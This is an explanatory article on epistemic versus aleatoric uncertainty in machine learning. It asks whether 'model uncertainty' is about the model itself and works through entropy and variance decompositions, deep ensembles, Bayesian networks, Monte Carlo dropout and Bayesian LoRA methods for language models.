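# Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty in machine learning, and whether model uncertainty is about the model itself

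## The two kinds of uncertainty and three senses of "about the model"

Uncertainty quantification is the branch of machine learning that tries to measure how far a user should trust a given prediction. Researchers usually divide a predictor's uncertainty into two parts. Aleatoric uncertainty is uncertainty about an outcome that no amount of further data of the same kind would remove. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge, and more data or information could reduce it. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) traces the names to the Latin *alea*, the rolling of dice, and the Greek *episteme*, knowledge. People often add that the aleatoric part belongs to the data and the epistemic part to the model.

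Suppose a forecaster has one coin that she knows is fair and another, from a joke shop, whose bias she does not know. She gives heads a 50% chance on the next toss of either coin. A long run of heads would not change her forecast for the fair coin, because she already knows its chance of heads, but the same run from the joke-shop coin would raise her forecast for that coin. Her uncertainty about the fair coin is entirely aleatoric, while her uncertainty about the joke-shop coin is both epistemic and aleatoric. She does not know the joke-shop coin's bias, which further tosses would gradually reveal, and even someone who knew it would normally be unsure how the next toss will land.

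*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019), a widely used introduction, makes the same point with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. The possible answers are the same as for a coin toss, and someone who doesn't know Swahili may find them equally likely, but a dictionary removes the doubt completely.

A machine-learning system learns to make such forecasts from examples. *Machine Learning* (Duarte, Seljak and Terao, 2025), a review chapter for particle physicists, describes a detector whose sensors record deposits of energy. The task is to tell whether an electron or a proton left them, and the training data are sensor readings labeled with the right answer. A neural network defines a large family of functions from readings to answers, and its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, determine which function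 it uses. Training changes the weights in small steps to lower the average error on the examples. The network can then make predictions for new readings.

In a task like this, the model often predicts a probability for each possible answer. Entropy measures how evenly those probabilities are spread. It is zero when one answer has all the probability and greatest when every answer is equally likely. Entropy alone cannot distinguish the two coins, since both forecasts are fifty-fifty. Many methods therefore compare the predictions of several weight settings that fit the training data, and treat the disagreement among them as the epistemic part of the uncertainty.

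### From the theory of probability to neural networks

The distinction is much older than machine learning. "Probability" can refer to the degree of belief that some evidence warrants, or to the tendency of dice and similar devices to produce stable frequencies. The best-known treatment of this double meaning is the chapter *Duality* in the philosopher Ian Hacking's 1975 book *The Emergence of Probability*. Hacking called probability "Janus-faced", after the Roman god with two faces. *Two faces of probability*, a page for the general public from Understanding Uncertainty, takes up the same image.

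Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023) trace the later history of the terms in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*. Work on modelling and risk, notably by Hora in 1996 and by Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen in 2009, turned two notions of probability into two components of a total uncertainty. In this early usage, epistemic uncertainty was the modeller's lack of knowledge about the "behaviour of the system". Anything that improved that knowledge reduced the uncertainty, including expert judgement, extra variables or a better form for the equations. Senge and colleagues brought the distinction into machine learning in 2014 and applied it to medical decisions.

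Deep learning researchers took up the distinction a few years later. In *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, Kendall and Gal (2017) built networks that label every pixel of a street scene or estimate its depth, and mapped both uncertainties over each image. Aleatoric uncertainty was high along object edges and on distant objects, while epistemic uncertainty was high on pixels that were hard to interpret. In one case, the network missed a footpath, and epistemic uncertainty rose there but aleatoric uncertainty did not.

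The object of the missing knowledge had narrowed on the way. Deep networks are so flexible that, as Gruber and colleagues observe, researchers came to assume that some setting of the weights matches the truth. On that assumption the only thing left to learn is the right weights, and more training data will supply it. What had been ignorance about a physical system became uncertainty about the parameters of a network, often under the name "model uncertainty". (The line between the two kinds is itself in dispute. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) notes that it moves with the chosen model class, and *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) objects that the usual formal definitions mix different quantities.)

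### Three things called "the model"

The new name causes confusion because "model" has at least three meanings, and the particle detector example includes all of them. The *model class* is the set of functions or hypotheses a learning method can choose among, here everything the network could compute under some setting of its weights. The *trained network* is the particular system that training produces, with its stored weights. A scientist's *theory of the data source* is an account of the process in the world that produces the data, here the physics of electrons and protons and of the detector they hit.

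Duarte and colleagues warn physicists that "the model" means different things in the two fields. In physics it usually refers to the physical theory or the simulation of the detector, so epistemic uncertainty is doubt about whether those are right. In machine learning it usually refers to the trained network or the class of functions. Their explanation, which seems right, is that someone who classifies photographs of cats and dogs has no theory of how the photographs came about, and so has little to be uncertain about except the parameters. They add that uncertainty about parameters has little to do with what particle physicists mean by systematic uncertainty. For many analyses, they advise treating the trained network as a fixed function and keeping doubts about the data separate from the question of how else its training might have gone.

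Even within machine learning, "model" has more than one meaning. Hüllermeier and Waegeman reserve "model uncertainty" for doubt about whether the model class is right, and use "approximation uncertainty" for doubt about how close the trained predictor comes to the best predictor in that class. They caution in a footnote that readers may take "model uncertainty" to mean uncertainty about a single hypothesis, since people call that a model too.

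Their account also separates two questions that the phrase "model uncertainty" conflates, who is ignorant and what they are ignorant of. They write that epistemic uncertainty refers to the epistemic state of the agent, which in machine learning is the learning algorithm. So the ignorance is the learner's, but it is about which predictor in the class is best, and that depends on how well each predictor fits the world. A person's ignorance of Swahili is likewise a state of that person, even though it is about the language.

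Kendall and Gal use "model" in two senses in a single paper. They call epistemic uncertainty "a property of the model and not of the data", which suggests the network. They also describe it as "our ignorance about which model generated our collected data". Since no network generated their street scenes, "model" here has to mean a description of the data source, and the ignorance is now "ours". Their poster for the same work refers to what the model "doesn't know due to lack of training data", which attributes the ignorance to the network again.

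### Origin, tracking and content

In a recent position paper, *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models*, Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue that the main source of uncertainty in AI is a shortage of good training data, and that this uncertainty is epistemic "as it concerns the model itself". Manchingal repeats the wording in her doctoral thesis, *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025).

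Yet the same paragraph of the position paper traces epistemic uncertainty to a lack of knowledge "about the system", using a deck of cards as the example. The chance of drawing the ace of spades is 1 in 52 if the deck is standard. An unfamiliar deck might contain jokers, duplicates or missing cards, so the uncertainty is about the deck, and each card drawn reduces it. The thesis gives the example of a gambler choosing among roulette wheels without knowing how each one works, which is uncertainty about the wheels. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating the two uncertainties together, describes epistemic uncertainty throughout as a lack of knowledge about the underlying data-generating process.

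These statements need not contradict each other, because "about the model" can bear three readings of quite different strength.

- On the *origin reading*, an estimate is about the model in the sense that the uncertainty arises from the model's lack of data or capacity. A hiker with an old map is unsure whether a footbridge still stands. The map's age is why she is unsure, and the bridge is what she is unsure about.
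- On the *tracking reading*, an estimate is about the model in the sense that it varies with the model's own knowledge and not merely with the difficulty of the question. A pupil reading a foreign text aloud pauses before the words she has not learned, including easy ones that the rest of the class knows.
- On the *content reading*, an estimate is about the model in the sense that it represents the model's own states, so that facts about those states make it correct or incorrect. Someone who says "I never learned the capital of Chad" has made a statement about himself. To check it one would look into his schooling, and an atlas would be no help.

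Manchingal and colleagues' sentence comes right after a remark about insufficient training data, so the origin reading fits it most easily. Read that way, the claim is hard to dispute but rather weak. A reader who takes it as support for one of the stronger readings is mistaken, because it implies neither of them.

An uncertainty can arise from ignorance even if the estimate of it doesn't vary with that ignorance. A new clerk at an information desk, for example, might add "but I may be wrong" to every answer because he is inexperienced, even when he has mastered the question. Evidential networks are trained to output an uncertainty estimate along with the prediction, and their designers meant the epistemic estimate to reflect missing data. Manchingal and colleagues note that with many of the training objectives in use, this estimate fails to fall as data accumulate.

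A signal can also track something without representing it. The pupil's pauses follow her vocabulary closely, and a teacher could time them to work out which words to revise. But a pause is neither true nor false. It is evidence about the pupil in the way that a fever is evidence about a patient. To represent her vocabulary, a pause would have to be capable of getting it wrong, and even a tight correlation is not enough for that. A pupil can also say something about herself that doesn't track what she knows, for example by announcing that she knows every word on the page.

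Much of the evidence researchers offer concerns tracking. In *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026), for example, a text classifier's epistemic score rose with its errors. On a dataset that recorded how much human annotators disagreed, the aleatoric score instead followed their disagreement, with a correlation of 0.78. This gives the tracking reading some support, but less than it may appear. Classifiers generally make more mistakes on hard material, including material people agree on, so a score that measured only difficulty could also rise with errors. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to test whether the score predicts the classifier's own errors better than those of a second model with different gaps in its training. Even that test would not settle whether the content reading is correct.

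The hardest cases to classify are probabilities that are themselves uncertain. Hüllermeier and Waegeman borrow an example from Kull and Flach. A weather forecaster may be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, but very uncertain about her estimate of 20% for another day because she has little data. If she calls the 20% shaky, she may mean that her records are thin, which can be checked by looking at her files. Or she may mean that the real chance could easily be 5% or 40%, which is a claim only about the weather. The thin records are her reason for giving the wider range, but they are not part of that claim. A machine's epistemic score could be either kind of claim, and the number alone would not show which.

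For many practical purposes, it doesn't matter whether an estimate of epistemic uncertainty describes the system that produced it or the thing being predicted. An engineer who wants a system to pass doubtful cases to a person, or to request the most useful new training examples, needs a score that rises and falls in the right places. But the distinction matters a good deal for what people may conclude about the system. The literature readily uses the language of self-knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman mention neural networks' "limited awareness" of their own competence, and Manchingal writes in her thesis that an ideal learning system "should be aware of how confident it is in its own predictions". A program of a few lines could count heads and tails for the joke-shop coin and print an estimate of the bias, with a margin that shrinks as the program sees more tosses. The margin exists because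 the program has seen a limited number of tosses. If every estimate of epistemic uncertainty describes the system that produced it, this margin describes the program, and a tally counter has a minimal form of self-awareness. One could accept that and conclude that this kind of self-awareness is easy to achieve and tells us almost nothing about a system that has it. Or one could hold that the margin is a statement about the coin, in which case a far larger network doesn't describe itself merely by printing the same sort of margin.

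## How ensembles and Bayesian networks compute the split

The program that tallies coin tosses has one unknown, the coin's bias, while a neural network may have millions of weights. Measuring disagreement among candidates works much the same way for both, except that the network's candidates are possible settings of its weights rather than possible biases of the coin.

The methods all use the same arithmetic but find the candidates in different ways, and this difference has a large effect on the score.

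### Dividing entropy and dividing variance

Write x for the input, y for the outcome and w for one setting of the weights. Each setting gives a forecast p(y | x, w). Averaging these forecasts, with more say for the settings that the data make more plausible, gives the overall forecast p(y | x). To find the entropy H of a forecast, one multiplies each probability by its base-2 logarithm, adds up the results and reverses the sign. The unit is the bit, and a fifty-fifty forecast has an entropy of exactly one bit. The usual decomposition is then:

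H[p(y | x)] = average over w of H[p(y | x, w)] + I(y; w)

The left side is the total uncertainty, and the average on the right is the aleatoric part. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) explains why. Fixing w removes any doubt about the weights, so any entropy left in the forecast has to come from noise. Nobody knows which w to fix, so one averages over w. The last term, I(y; w), is the epistemic part, the mutual information between the outcome and the weights. Software usually computes it by subtracting the aleatoric part from the total.

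The equation is a classical result of information theory that holds for any pair of random variables, as *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) explains. The two terms therefore always add up to the total, but this doesn't show that they measure aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) calls the split a modelling convention, not a property of the data.

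For outcomes that are numbers, such as a distance or a temperature, researchers often use variance:

Var(y | x) = average over w of Var(y | x, w) + variance over w of the mean prediction

The average variance is the aleatoric part, which measures how much noise a typical setting of the weights predicts. The variance of the means is the epistemic part, which measures how far the settings differ in their central prediction. Variance is in squared units, so Depeweg and colleagues sometimes take square roots to return to the original scale.

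Entropy and variance suit different prediction tasks. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* derives both as the loss a forecaster should expect from her best forecast, given her own beliefs. If she predicts a single number and the loss is squared error, her expected loss is the variance. If she predicts probabilities and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability she gave to the actual outcome, it is the entropy.

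### An ensemble of two

In an ensemble with two members, suppose each member gives the probability that the outcome is 1 rather than 0. On input A, both members give 0.5. Their average is 0.5, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Each member's forecast also has an entropy of 1 bit, so the aleatoric part is 1 bit and the epistemic part is 0.

On input B, one member gives 0.9 and the other gives 0.1. The average is again 0.5 and the total is again 1 bit. But each member is fairly confident, with an entropy of −(0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1) = 0.469 bits. The aleatoric part is therefore 0.469 bits, and the remaining 0.531 bits are epistemic.

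An outcome that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0 has variance p(1 − p). On input B, the overall forecast has variance 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and each member's forecast has variance 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The members' means each lie 0.4 from the average, so their variance is 0.4² = 0.16. The total of 0.25 is therefore the sum of an aleatoric part, 0.09, and an epistemic part, 0.16. On input A, the whole 0.25 is aleatoric. The proportions depend on the measure used. On input B, the epistemic share is 64% in variance but 53% in entropy.

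Mutual information is symmetric, so the figure of 0.531 can also be calculated as the reduction in uncertainty about which member is right from seeing the outcome. Suppose that one of the two members is right and that each is equally likely to be, which amounts to 1 bit of uncertainty. If the outcome on input B is 1, the odds become nine to one in favor of the member that gave 0.9, and the uncertainty falls to 0.469 bits. An outcome of 0 favors the other member by the same odds, so either outcome removes 0.531 bits. On input A, the outcome wouldn't favor either member, so it would remove none.

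This is why the score is useful for choosing what to label next. Depeweg and colleagues show that observing the outcome for the input with the highest mutual information should give the learner the most information about the weights. Because mutual information is symmetric, the score measures both how much the weights would reveal about the outcome and how much the outcome would reveal about the weights.

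If the two members gave 1 and 0, the entire bit of uncertainty would be epistemic. ICLR Blogposts' *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* contrasts this view with a rival approach that counts the remaining candidates. Under that approach, the epistemic uncertainty here would be close to zero because only two candidates are left.

### The same coin with more evidence

The joke-shop coin is an example with a continuous range of candidates. A Beta distribution is a standard way to describe beliefs about a quantity between 0 and 1, such as a coin's chance of heads, and its two parameters behave like counts. Someone who starts with every bias equally plausible and then sees one head and one tail should end up with Beta(2,2), a broad hump centered on 0.5. After 100 heads and 100 tails, the belief should be Beta(101,101), a narrow spike in the same place. These are called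 second-order distributions because they spread belief over possible probabilities.

Both beliefs give a forecast of 0.5 for the next toss, with a total variance of 0.25. The epistemic part is the variance of the belief, and the rest is aleatoric. The total therefore splits into 0.20 aleatoric and 0.05 epistemic for Beta(2,2), and about 0.2488 and 0.0012 for Beta(101,101). Measured with entropy instead, the epistemic part falls from about 0.158 bits to about 0.004. *Analytic Mutual Information in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022) gives exact formulas of this kind for neural networks, using the Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta to more than two outcomes.

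The coin may well be the same in both cases. Only the learner's evidence has changed, and the epistemic part has fallen by a factor of about forty. This fits the origin reading, though the belief that narrowed was about the coin.

The aleatoric part has changed too, from 0.20 to 0.2488. If the coin is fair, the variance of a toss is 0.25 however many tosses the learner has seen. The early figure is too low because the broad belief includes lopsided coins, whose tosses are easier to predict. So the aleatoric number also depends on what the learner has seen. For this reason, *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* treats the average entropy as only an estimator of the uncertainty that would remain with unlimited data.

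### Deep ensembles

One can compute the updated belief exactly for a coin but not for a large network. Ordinary training doesn't attempt it and produces only one setting of the weights, so there is no disagreement between settings to measure. According to Hüllermeier and Waegeman, a standard network yields probabilities but no information about how much confidence those probabilities deserve.

The simplest remedy is to train several networks. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed the following recipe:

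1. Choose the number of networks. They recommended five.
2. Give each network its own random starting weights.
3. Train each one separately on the whole training set, with the examples in a different random order. The loss should be a proper scoring rule, meaning one on which no forecast does better on average than the true probabilities.
4. For a new input, run all the networks and average their probabilities.

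They also tried an optional step, adding copies of the training examples that were slightly altered to be hard for the network. When the outcome is a number, each network predicts a mean and a variance. The combined variance is the average of the predicted variances plus the variance of the means, as in the decomposition above.

The recipe trains every network on the same examples, varying only their order and the starting weights, and the computer has to store every network in full. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also tried training each network on its own random resample of the data, which contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, but performance got worse. When members of a deep ensemble disagree, the same examples have led them to different functions, which suggests that the examples were not enough to determine a single function. Most of the disagreement comes from the random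 starting weights. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) compared ensembles of small language models and found that varying the order of the data as well as the starting weights increased disagreement by only about 4% on average.

An ensemble approximates the set of all functions that fit the data with a handful of networks, weighted equally. Five training runs are not guaranteed to be a fair sample of that set. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented the method as an alternative to Bayesian networks. They argued that Bayesian averaging assumes one hypothesis in the model class is true and gradually concentrates on it, whereas an ensemble combines its members, which may work better when the truth lies outside the class. Gillis and Trappenberg describe later work that interprets deep ensembles as approximate Bayesian averaging, because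 training from different initial weights tends to reach different regions of good weights.

### Variational Bayesian networks

A Bayesian neural network starts with a prior, a probability distribution that says how plausible each setting of the weights is before training. Training data update the prior to a posterior, which favors settings that were plausible under the prior and predict the training examples well. The ideal forecast averages the network's predictions over the whole posterior, but this average is infeasible to compute for a network of any practical size.

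Variational methods replace the posterior with the closest match from a simpler family of distributions. Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, made this practical with a method they called Bayes by Backprop. Each weight has a mean and a spread in place of a single value. One round of training goes as follows:

1. Draw a random number for each weight from a standard bell curve.
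2. Multiply it by that weight's spread and add the mean. This gives one ordinary network.
3. Compute a cost with two parts: how badly this network predicts the training examples, and how far the distribution over weights has moved from the prior.
4. Adjust the means and spreads to lower the cost.

To make a forecast, the software draws several sets of weights around the values that training settled on, runs the network with each set and averages the results. The separate forecasts go into the decomposition just as those from the members of an ensemble do. Blundell and colleagues describe the result as an infinite ensemble, although it only doubles storage, to two numbers per weight.

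In the usual version of the infinite ensemble, each weight varies independently, following a bell curve around one central value. A large network usually has many separate regions of good weights, and such a distribution covers only one of them, so the ensemble is less varied than "infinite" suggests. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, variational networks systematically underestimate epistemic uncertainty for this reason.

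Depeweg and colleagues found that the choice of approximation to the distribution over weights can change the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, even when the formula stays the same. They compared several approximations against Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method that serves as a reference for the true posterior. One gave a similar split, but two others, including the standard variational method, did not.

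Depeweg and colleagues also tested whether the epistemic part is useful. They gave their networks an extra random input to represent unrecorded influences, which lets a network learn complicated kinds of noise. In one test they drew 750 points from a noisy curve, with few points in some stretches. The epistemic score was high in those stretches, but the total uncertainty did not identify them. Another test used a simulated environment in which an agent that goes past one edge of a square returns to the opposite side. The epistemic score was highest near that edge, although the data were sparsest elsewhere, in one corner. They explain that the behavior near the edge is harder to learn and so requires more data.

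Using the score to choose new training points in this environment gave an average test log-likelihood of 1.18 (higher is better), against 0.57 using total uncertainty. On a problem where total uncertainty and its epistemic part rose and fell together, the two strategies performed about equally. The networks were tiny and the problems artificial, but the results show that the score can reflect more than the number of nearby examples. This also makes the score hard to interpret, because a high value near the edge depends both on what the learner has not yet worked out and on how difficult that part of the environment is.

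### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout was originally a way to stop networks from memorizing their training data. During training, the software switches off a random selection of the network's units for each example, and at prediction time it normally leaves them all on. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed keeping the random switching at prediction time:

1. Train one network with dropout in the usual way.
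2. For a new input, switch off a random selection of units and record the output.
3. Repeat this many times with new random selections.
4. Use the average output as the prediction and the variance of the outputs as the uncertainty about the model, and add a fixed amount for noise.

Monte Carlo dropout stores a single set of weights and varies which units are active. It needs no change to a network that already uses dropout, which explains much of its popularity. In the original version, the noise term for numerical predictions was calculated from the dropout probability, the amount of data, the penalty on large weights and an assumption about how smooth the function is. This term was the same for every input, so only the epistemic part could vary between inputs. Kendall and Gal later had the network predict a separate noise level for each input.

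Gal and Ghahramani justified the method by proving that training with dropout amounts to fitting an approximate posterior for a deep Gaussian process, a statistical model that assigns probabilities directly to functions. In this crude approximation, columns of weights are either present or set to zero. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues objected that any sensible approximation to a posterior has to depend on the training data, but people often choose the dropout rate without using the data. They thought it more plausible to regard the masked networks as an ensemble with shared weights.

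Gillis and Trappenberg point out that the dropout rate controls both the protection against memorizing and the size of the reported uncertainty. Two engineers with the same data and architecture could therefore report different amounts of epistemic uncertainty because they chose different dropout rates. Such a score is informative about a network's knowledge only when compared with other scores from the same network.

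Comparisons of that kind can still be informative. Gal and Ghahramani trained networks on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide from Mauna Loa in Hawaii and tested them far beyond the period of the data. A standard network predicted an absurd value with no sign of uncertainty. With dropout left on, the same network predicted no better, but its outputs varied so widely that a user would know not to rely on them.

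### Current practice and large models

The formulas have hardly changed since then. *Accelerated Execution of Bayesian Neural Networks using a Single Probabilistic Forward Pass* (2025) describes the average entropy of the sampled forecasts and the mutual information as the common choices for classification. For numerical outcomes, it describes an extra output that predicts the noise. *JUCAL* calls mutual information the widely adopted way to divide uncertainty in classification.

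In their survey, Gillis and Trappenberg regard deep ensembles as the gold standard. In the comparisons they cite, ensembles outperform approximate Bayesian networks on accuracy, calibration (how well confidence matches actual success rates), and detection of inputs unlike the training data. Ensembles still commonly have five members, and adding more brings diminishing returns. They also report that the advantage of ensembles narrows once the individual networks are well calibrated.

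An ensemble of five networks takes five times the computing and storage of one, so researchers have designed ensembles whose members share most of their weights or differ only in the final layer. But members that share weights may agree simply because they are nearly the same network. Gillis and Trappenberg cite a 2026 finding that this happens with BatchEnsemble, a popular method in which each member slightly rescales a common set of weights. Its members compute almost identical functions, so their agreement on an input is weak evidence that the training data determined the answer.

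Ensembles of large language models require even more compute, and *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation* (2026) calls full ensembles prohibitive at billions of parameters. It instead measures disagreement among small "draft" models as a proxy for the large model's epistemic uncertainty.

A more common approach builds on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adapts a trained model to a new task with little compute. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains only a small add-on, the adapter. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026), a benchmark for Bayesian versions of LoRA, describes the general procedure, which is to learn a distribution over the adapter's weights, draw several samples from it, and average the resulting predictions.

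Recent methods differ mainly in what they make random:

- *BaLoRA* (2026) adds noise to some of the adapter's weights, in an amount that depends on the input, and leaves the average prediction the same as in ordinary LoRA.
- *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) allows distributions over the adapter with more complicated shapes than a bell curve.
- *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) learns a distribution over which dimensions of the adapter are switched on. That resembles dropout, except that the switching probabilities come from the data.
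- *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025) restricts the randomness to a very small space. It needs only about a thousand extra parameters, and this allowed its authors to handle a model four times as large as any in earlier work of this kind.

All of these methods leave the original model fixed. Their samples can differ where the new training data doesn't fully determine the adapter, but they share everything the original model learned. If the original model gives a wrong answer and the adapter doesn't change it, every sample will repeat the mistake and the epistemic score will be low.

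Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how much disagreement shared training removes. They trained small language models that had a common history up to some point and then continued separately, with the remaining data in different orders. They compared these with models trained independently from the start. According to the curve they fitted, models that separate halfway through training lose about 63% of the disagreement that independent models would show. Models that share the first 90% lose about 82%, though this figure extrapolates beyond the branching points they tested. Pairs that differed only in LoRA adapters, added at a late stage, disagreed two to four times less again than models in which all the weights had continued to train. (They acknowledge a study that found LoRA ensembles usefully diverse in classification, but it did not compare them with independently pretrained models.)

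In another experiment, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues penalized agreement during training to make the ensemble members differ. Disagreement rose at every model size, but the individual models got worse, which largely cancelled the benefit to the ensemble. The increase in disagreement came mostly from poorer members rather than from a better estimate of what the models had failed to learn.

Even fully independent ensembles miss errors that all members share, because those errors produce no disagreement. Measured disagreement also shrinks as models grow. The fitted trends imply that it falls by roughly 17% to 37% for every tenfold increase in parameters.

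### From internal quantities to a score

The software calculates an epistemic score from forecasts made under different stored weights, random draws or patterns of active units, and it doesn't need the true outcome. This doesn't mean that the score must describe those internal quantities, even though the weights appear in the formula for mutual information.

But a network also computes its ordinary forecasts from its weights. The network in the particle detector uses the reading and its weights to calculate an 80% chance that an electron left the reading. Physicists still treat the 80% as a claim about the particle, and they test it by checking how often particles given that forecast turn out to be electrons. The draft-model method separates what a score is computed from and what it describes even further, because it scores a large model by measuring disagreement among other models. An epistemic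 score may describe something different from what an ordinary forecast describes, but computing it from internal quantities is not enough to show that it does.

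## What the epistemic number estimates, according to theory

Physicists can check the 80% forecast against the particles, but to check an epistemic score, they would first need to know which true quantity to compare it with. Statisticians call this quantity the *estimand*, the value an estimate would have if it contained no error. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* proposes an estimand for the epistemic score and derives it starting from a decision rather than a network.

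### Uncertainty as expected loss

Suppose a forecaster must choose an action a before she knows an outcome z. A loss function ℓ(a, z) gives the cost of each action for each outcome, and p_n stands for her beliefs about z after n observations. She chooses a*, the action with the lowest average loss under those beliefs. Her uncertainty is that lowest average:

h[p_n] = average over z, drawn from p_n, of ℓ(a*, z)

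Her uncertainty is the loss she expects even if she acts as well as her beliefs allow. Variance and entropy are both expected losses of this kind, and other decisions give other measures. One of the paper's examples uses a loss that ignores outcomes below zero and penalizes errors more heavily as the outcome grows, which might suit someone planning flood defenses. Two people with the same beliefs can therefore have different amounts of uncertainty because they have different things at stake. The definition applies even if the beliefs are wrong.

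A further m observations reduce the uncertainty by h[p_n] − h[p_(n+m)], which can be negative. For example, someone starts out considering every bias of a coin equally plausible, and then sees nine heads and one tail. She now gives heads an 83% chance, with an entropy of 0.65 bits. Another tail would lower her forecast to 77% and raise the entropy to 0.78 bits.

How much the uncertainty changes depends on which data arrive, so we average the change over the data that the source would actually produce. As the number of new observations grows without limit, the average fall approaches the reducible part of the uncertainty, and the rest is irreducible.

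Three choices determine this split: the loss function, the method that turns data into predictions, and the policy for collecting data. The definition does not require random weights, so it covers a single ordinary network as well as an ensemble. It uses the method's actual updates, even where they differ from those of an ideal Bayesian. The collection policy does not affect the split in special cases, such as when the model class is correct, the updating is exact and the data cover the inputs densely, but it does under any misspecification.

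### The score after one toss

Nobody can calculate the true long-run fall in entropy, because it depends on endless data from a source that nobody fully knows. Researchers instead let the model simulate the future data, and often assume that it would update on them by Bayes' rule even if its real training works differently. Mutual information relies on both the simulated data and the assumed Bayesian updating. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* proves that, if endless data would single out one parameter setting, mutual information is a Bayes estimator of the true fall, which means it is the best guess under the learner's own beliefs when the penalty is squared error. It may still be a bad guess if those beliefs are far from the truth.

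Mutual information can be a bad estimate of how much a forecaster's entropy would fall with unlimited data. Suppose a coin is fair, but the forecaster doesn't know this and starts with every bias equally plausible. After the first toss lands heads, her forecast for heads is two thirds, with an entropy of 0.918 bits, and the mutual information between the next toss and the coin's bias is 0.197 bits. With endless tosses, her forecast would approach one half and its entropy would approach 1 bit. Her entropy would therefore rise by 0.082 bits, whereas the estimate was a fall of 0.197 bits. Mutual information is never negative, so it cannot represent a rise in entropy.

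Her arithmetic is correct, but she imagines future tosses from all the lopsided coins she still considers possible, while the real tosses will come from a fair coin. If she repeated the exercise with many coins from a box in which every bias was equally common, her scores would be right on average, though they can be far off for a particular coin.

The paper tested this by simulation in two simple settings. In one, a learner with Beta beliefs observed a fair coin; in the other, the data came from a bell curve with mean 1 and variance 1, and the learner was unsure of both values. After 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 observations, the paper compared mutual information with the true long-run fall, averaging the squared error over 50 repetitions. The estimate could be badly off with little data, but the error shrank as the learner's predictions approached the truth.

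The model classes were correct and the learners updated exactly, so the error came entirely from having seen too little data to simulate the future well. The score is therefore least reliable when data are scarce, which is also when people most want to know how much the learner is missing. A neural network's approximations add further error.

Experiments on real images fit this account. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, trained classifiers on 1% to 100% of the available examples. The noise in a task doesn't depend on the number of training examples, but in three of four cases the aleatoric estimate started high and fell as that number grew. With few examples, the epistemic estimate was mostly low even though the classifiers performed poorly. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* remarks that it would have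 been more accurate to assume that all the uncertainty was reducible.

This makes it puzzling that mutual information works well for choosing which examples to label. In the active-learning experiments that the paper revisits, total entropy usually estimated the long-run fall better than mutual information did, yet choosing examples by mutual information gave better predictions.

The proposed explanation is that mutual information also estimates how much the *next* observation will reveal about the parameters. The learner has to simulate only one observation to estimate this, which leaves less room for error. After the single head, the forecaster's score is 0.197 bits, while the true expected gain from the next toss of the fair coin is 0.123 bits. The score is therefore off by 0.074 as an estimate of that gain, compared with 0.279 as an estimate of the long-run fall. The simulations showed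 the same pattern, and someone choosing the next few labels cares mainly about the short run. The paper doesn't claim that this holds everywhere, and it adds that choosing data for their effect on the predictions of interest, rather than on the parameters, can work better still.

### Unseen data in place of unknown parameters

The account above uses future data to test a score. *Martingale posterior distributions* (Fong, Holmes and Walker, 2021) gives them a larger role, arguing that uncertainty about a parameter is uncertainty about observations that nobody has made. Someone who had seen the entire population could calculate the parameter, so any doubt about it must come from the part she hasn't seen.

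Pólya's urn shows how this works for a coin. Suppose the forecaster has seen one head and one tail. She puts two balls marked "heads" and two marked "tails" into an urn, draws one at random, and returns it with a new ball of the same kind. Each draw is an imaginary toss that follows her current forecast, and each added ball updates the forecast. After thousands of draws, the share of "heads" balls settles near some value, which differs from run to run. Over many runs, these values follow Beta(2,2), which is her belief about the coin's bias, even though she never drew a bias at random.

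Fong and colleagues trace the general result to a theorem that Joseph Doob published in 1949. They demonstrate it with ten measurements drawn from a bell curve with a true mean of 2 and a variance of 1. Starting from a prior centered on 0, ordinary Bayesian updating gives a posterior for the mean that is centered on 1.84 and has a variance of 1/11. They then repeatedly simulate 1,000 further measurements, updating the estimate after each one. The estimate settles on a different value in each run, and the distribution of these values closely matches the posterior. The values center on 1.84 rather than 2 because the simulated measurements add no information about the true mean.

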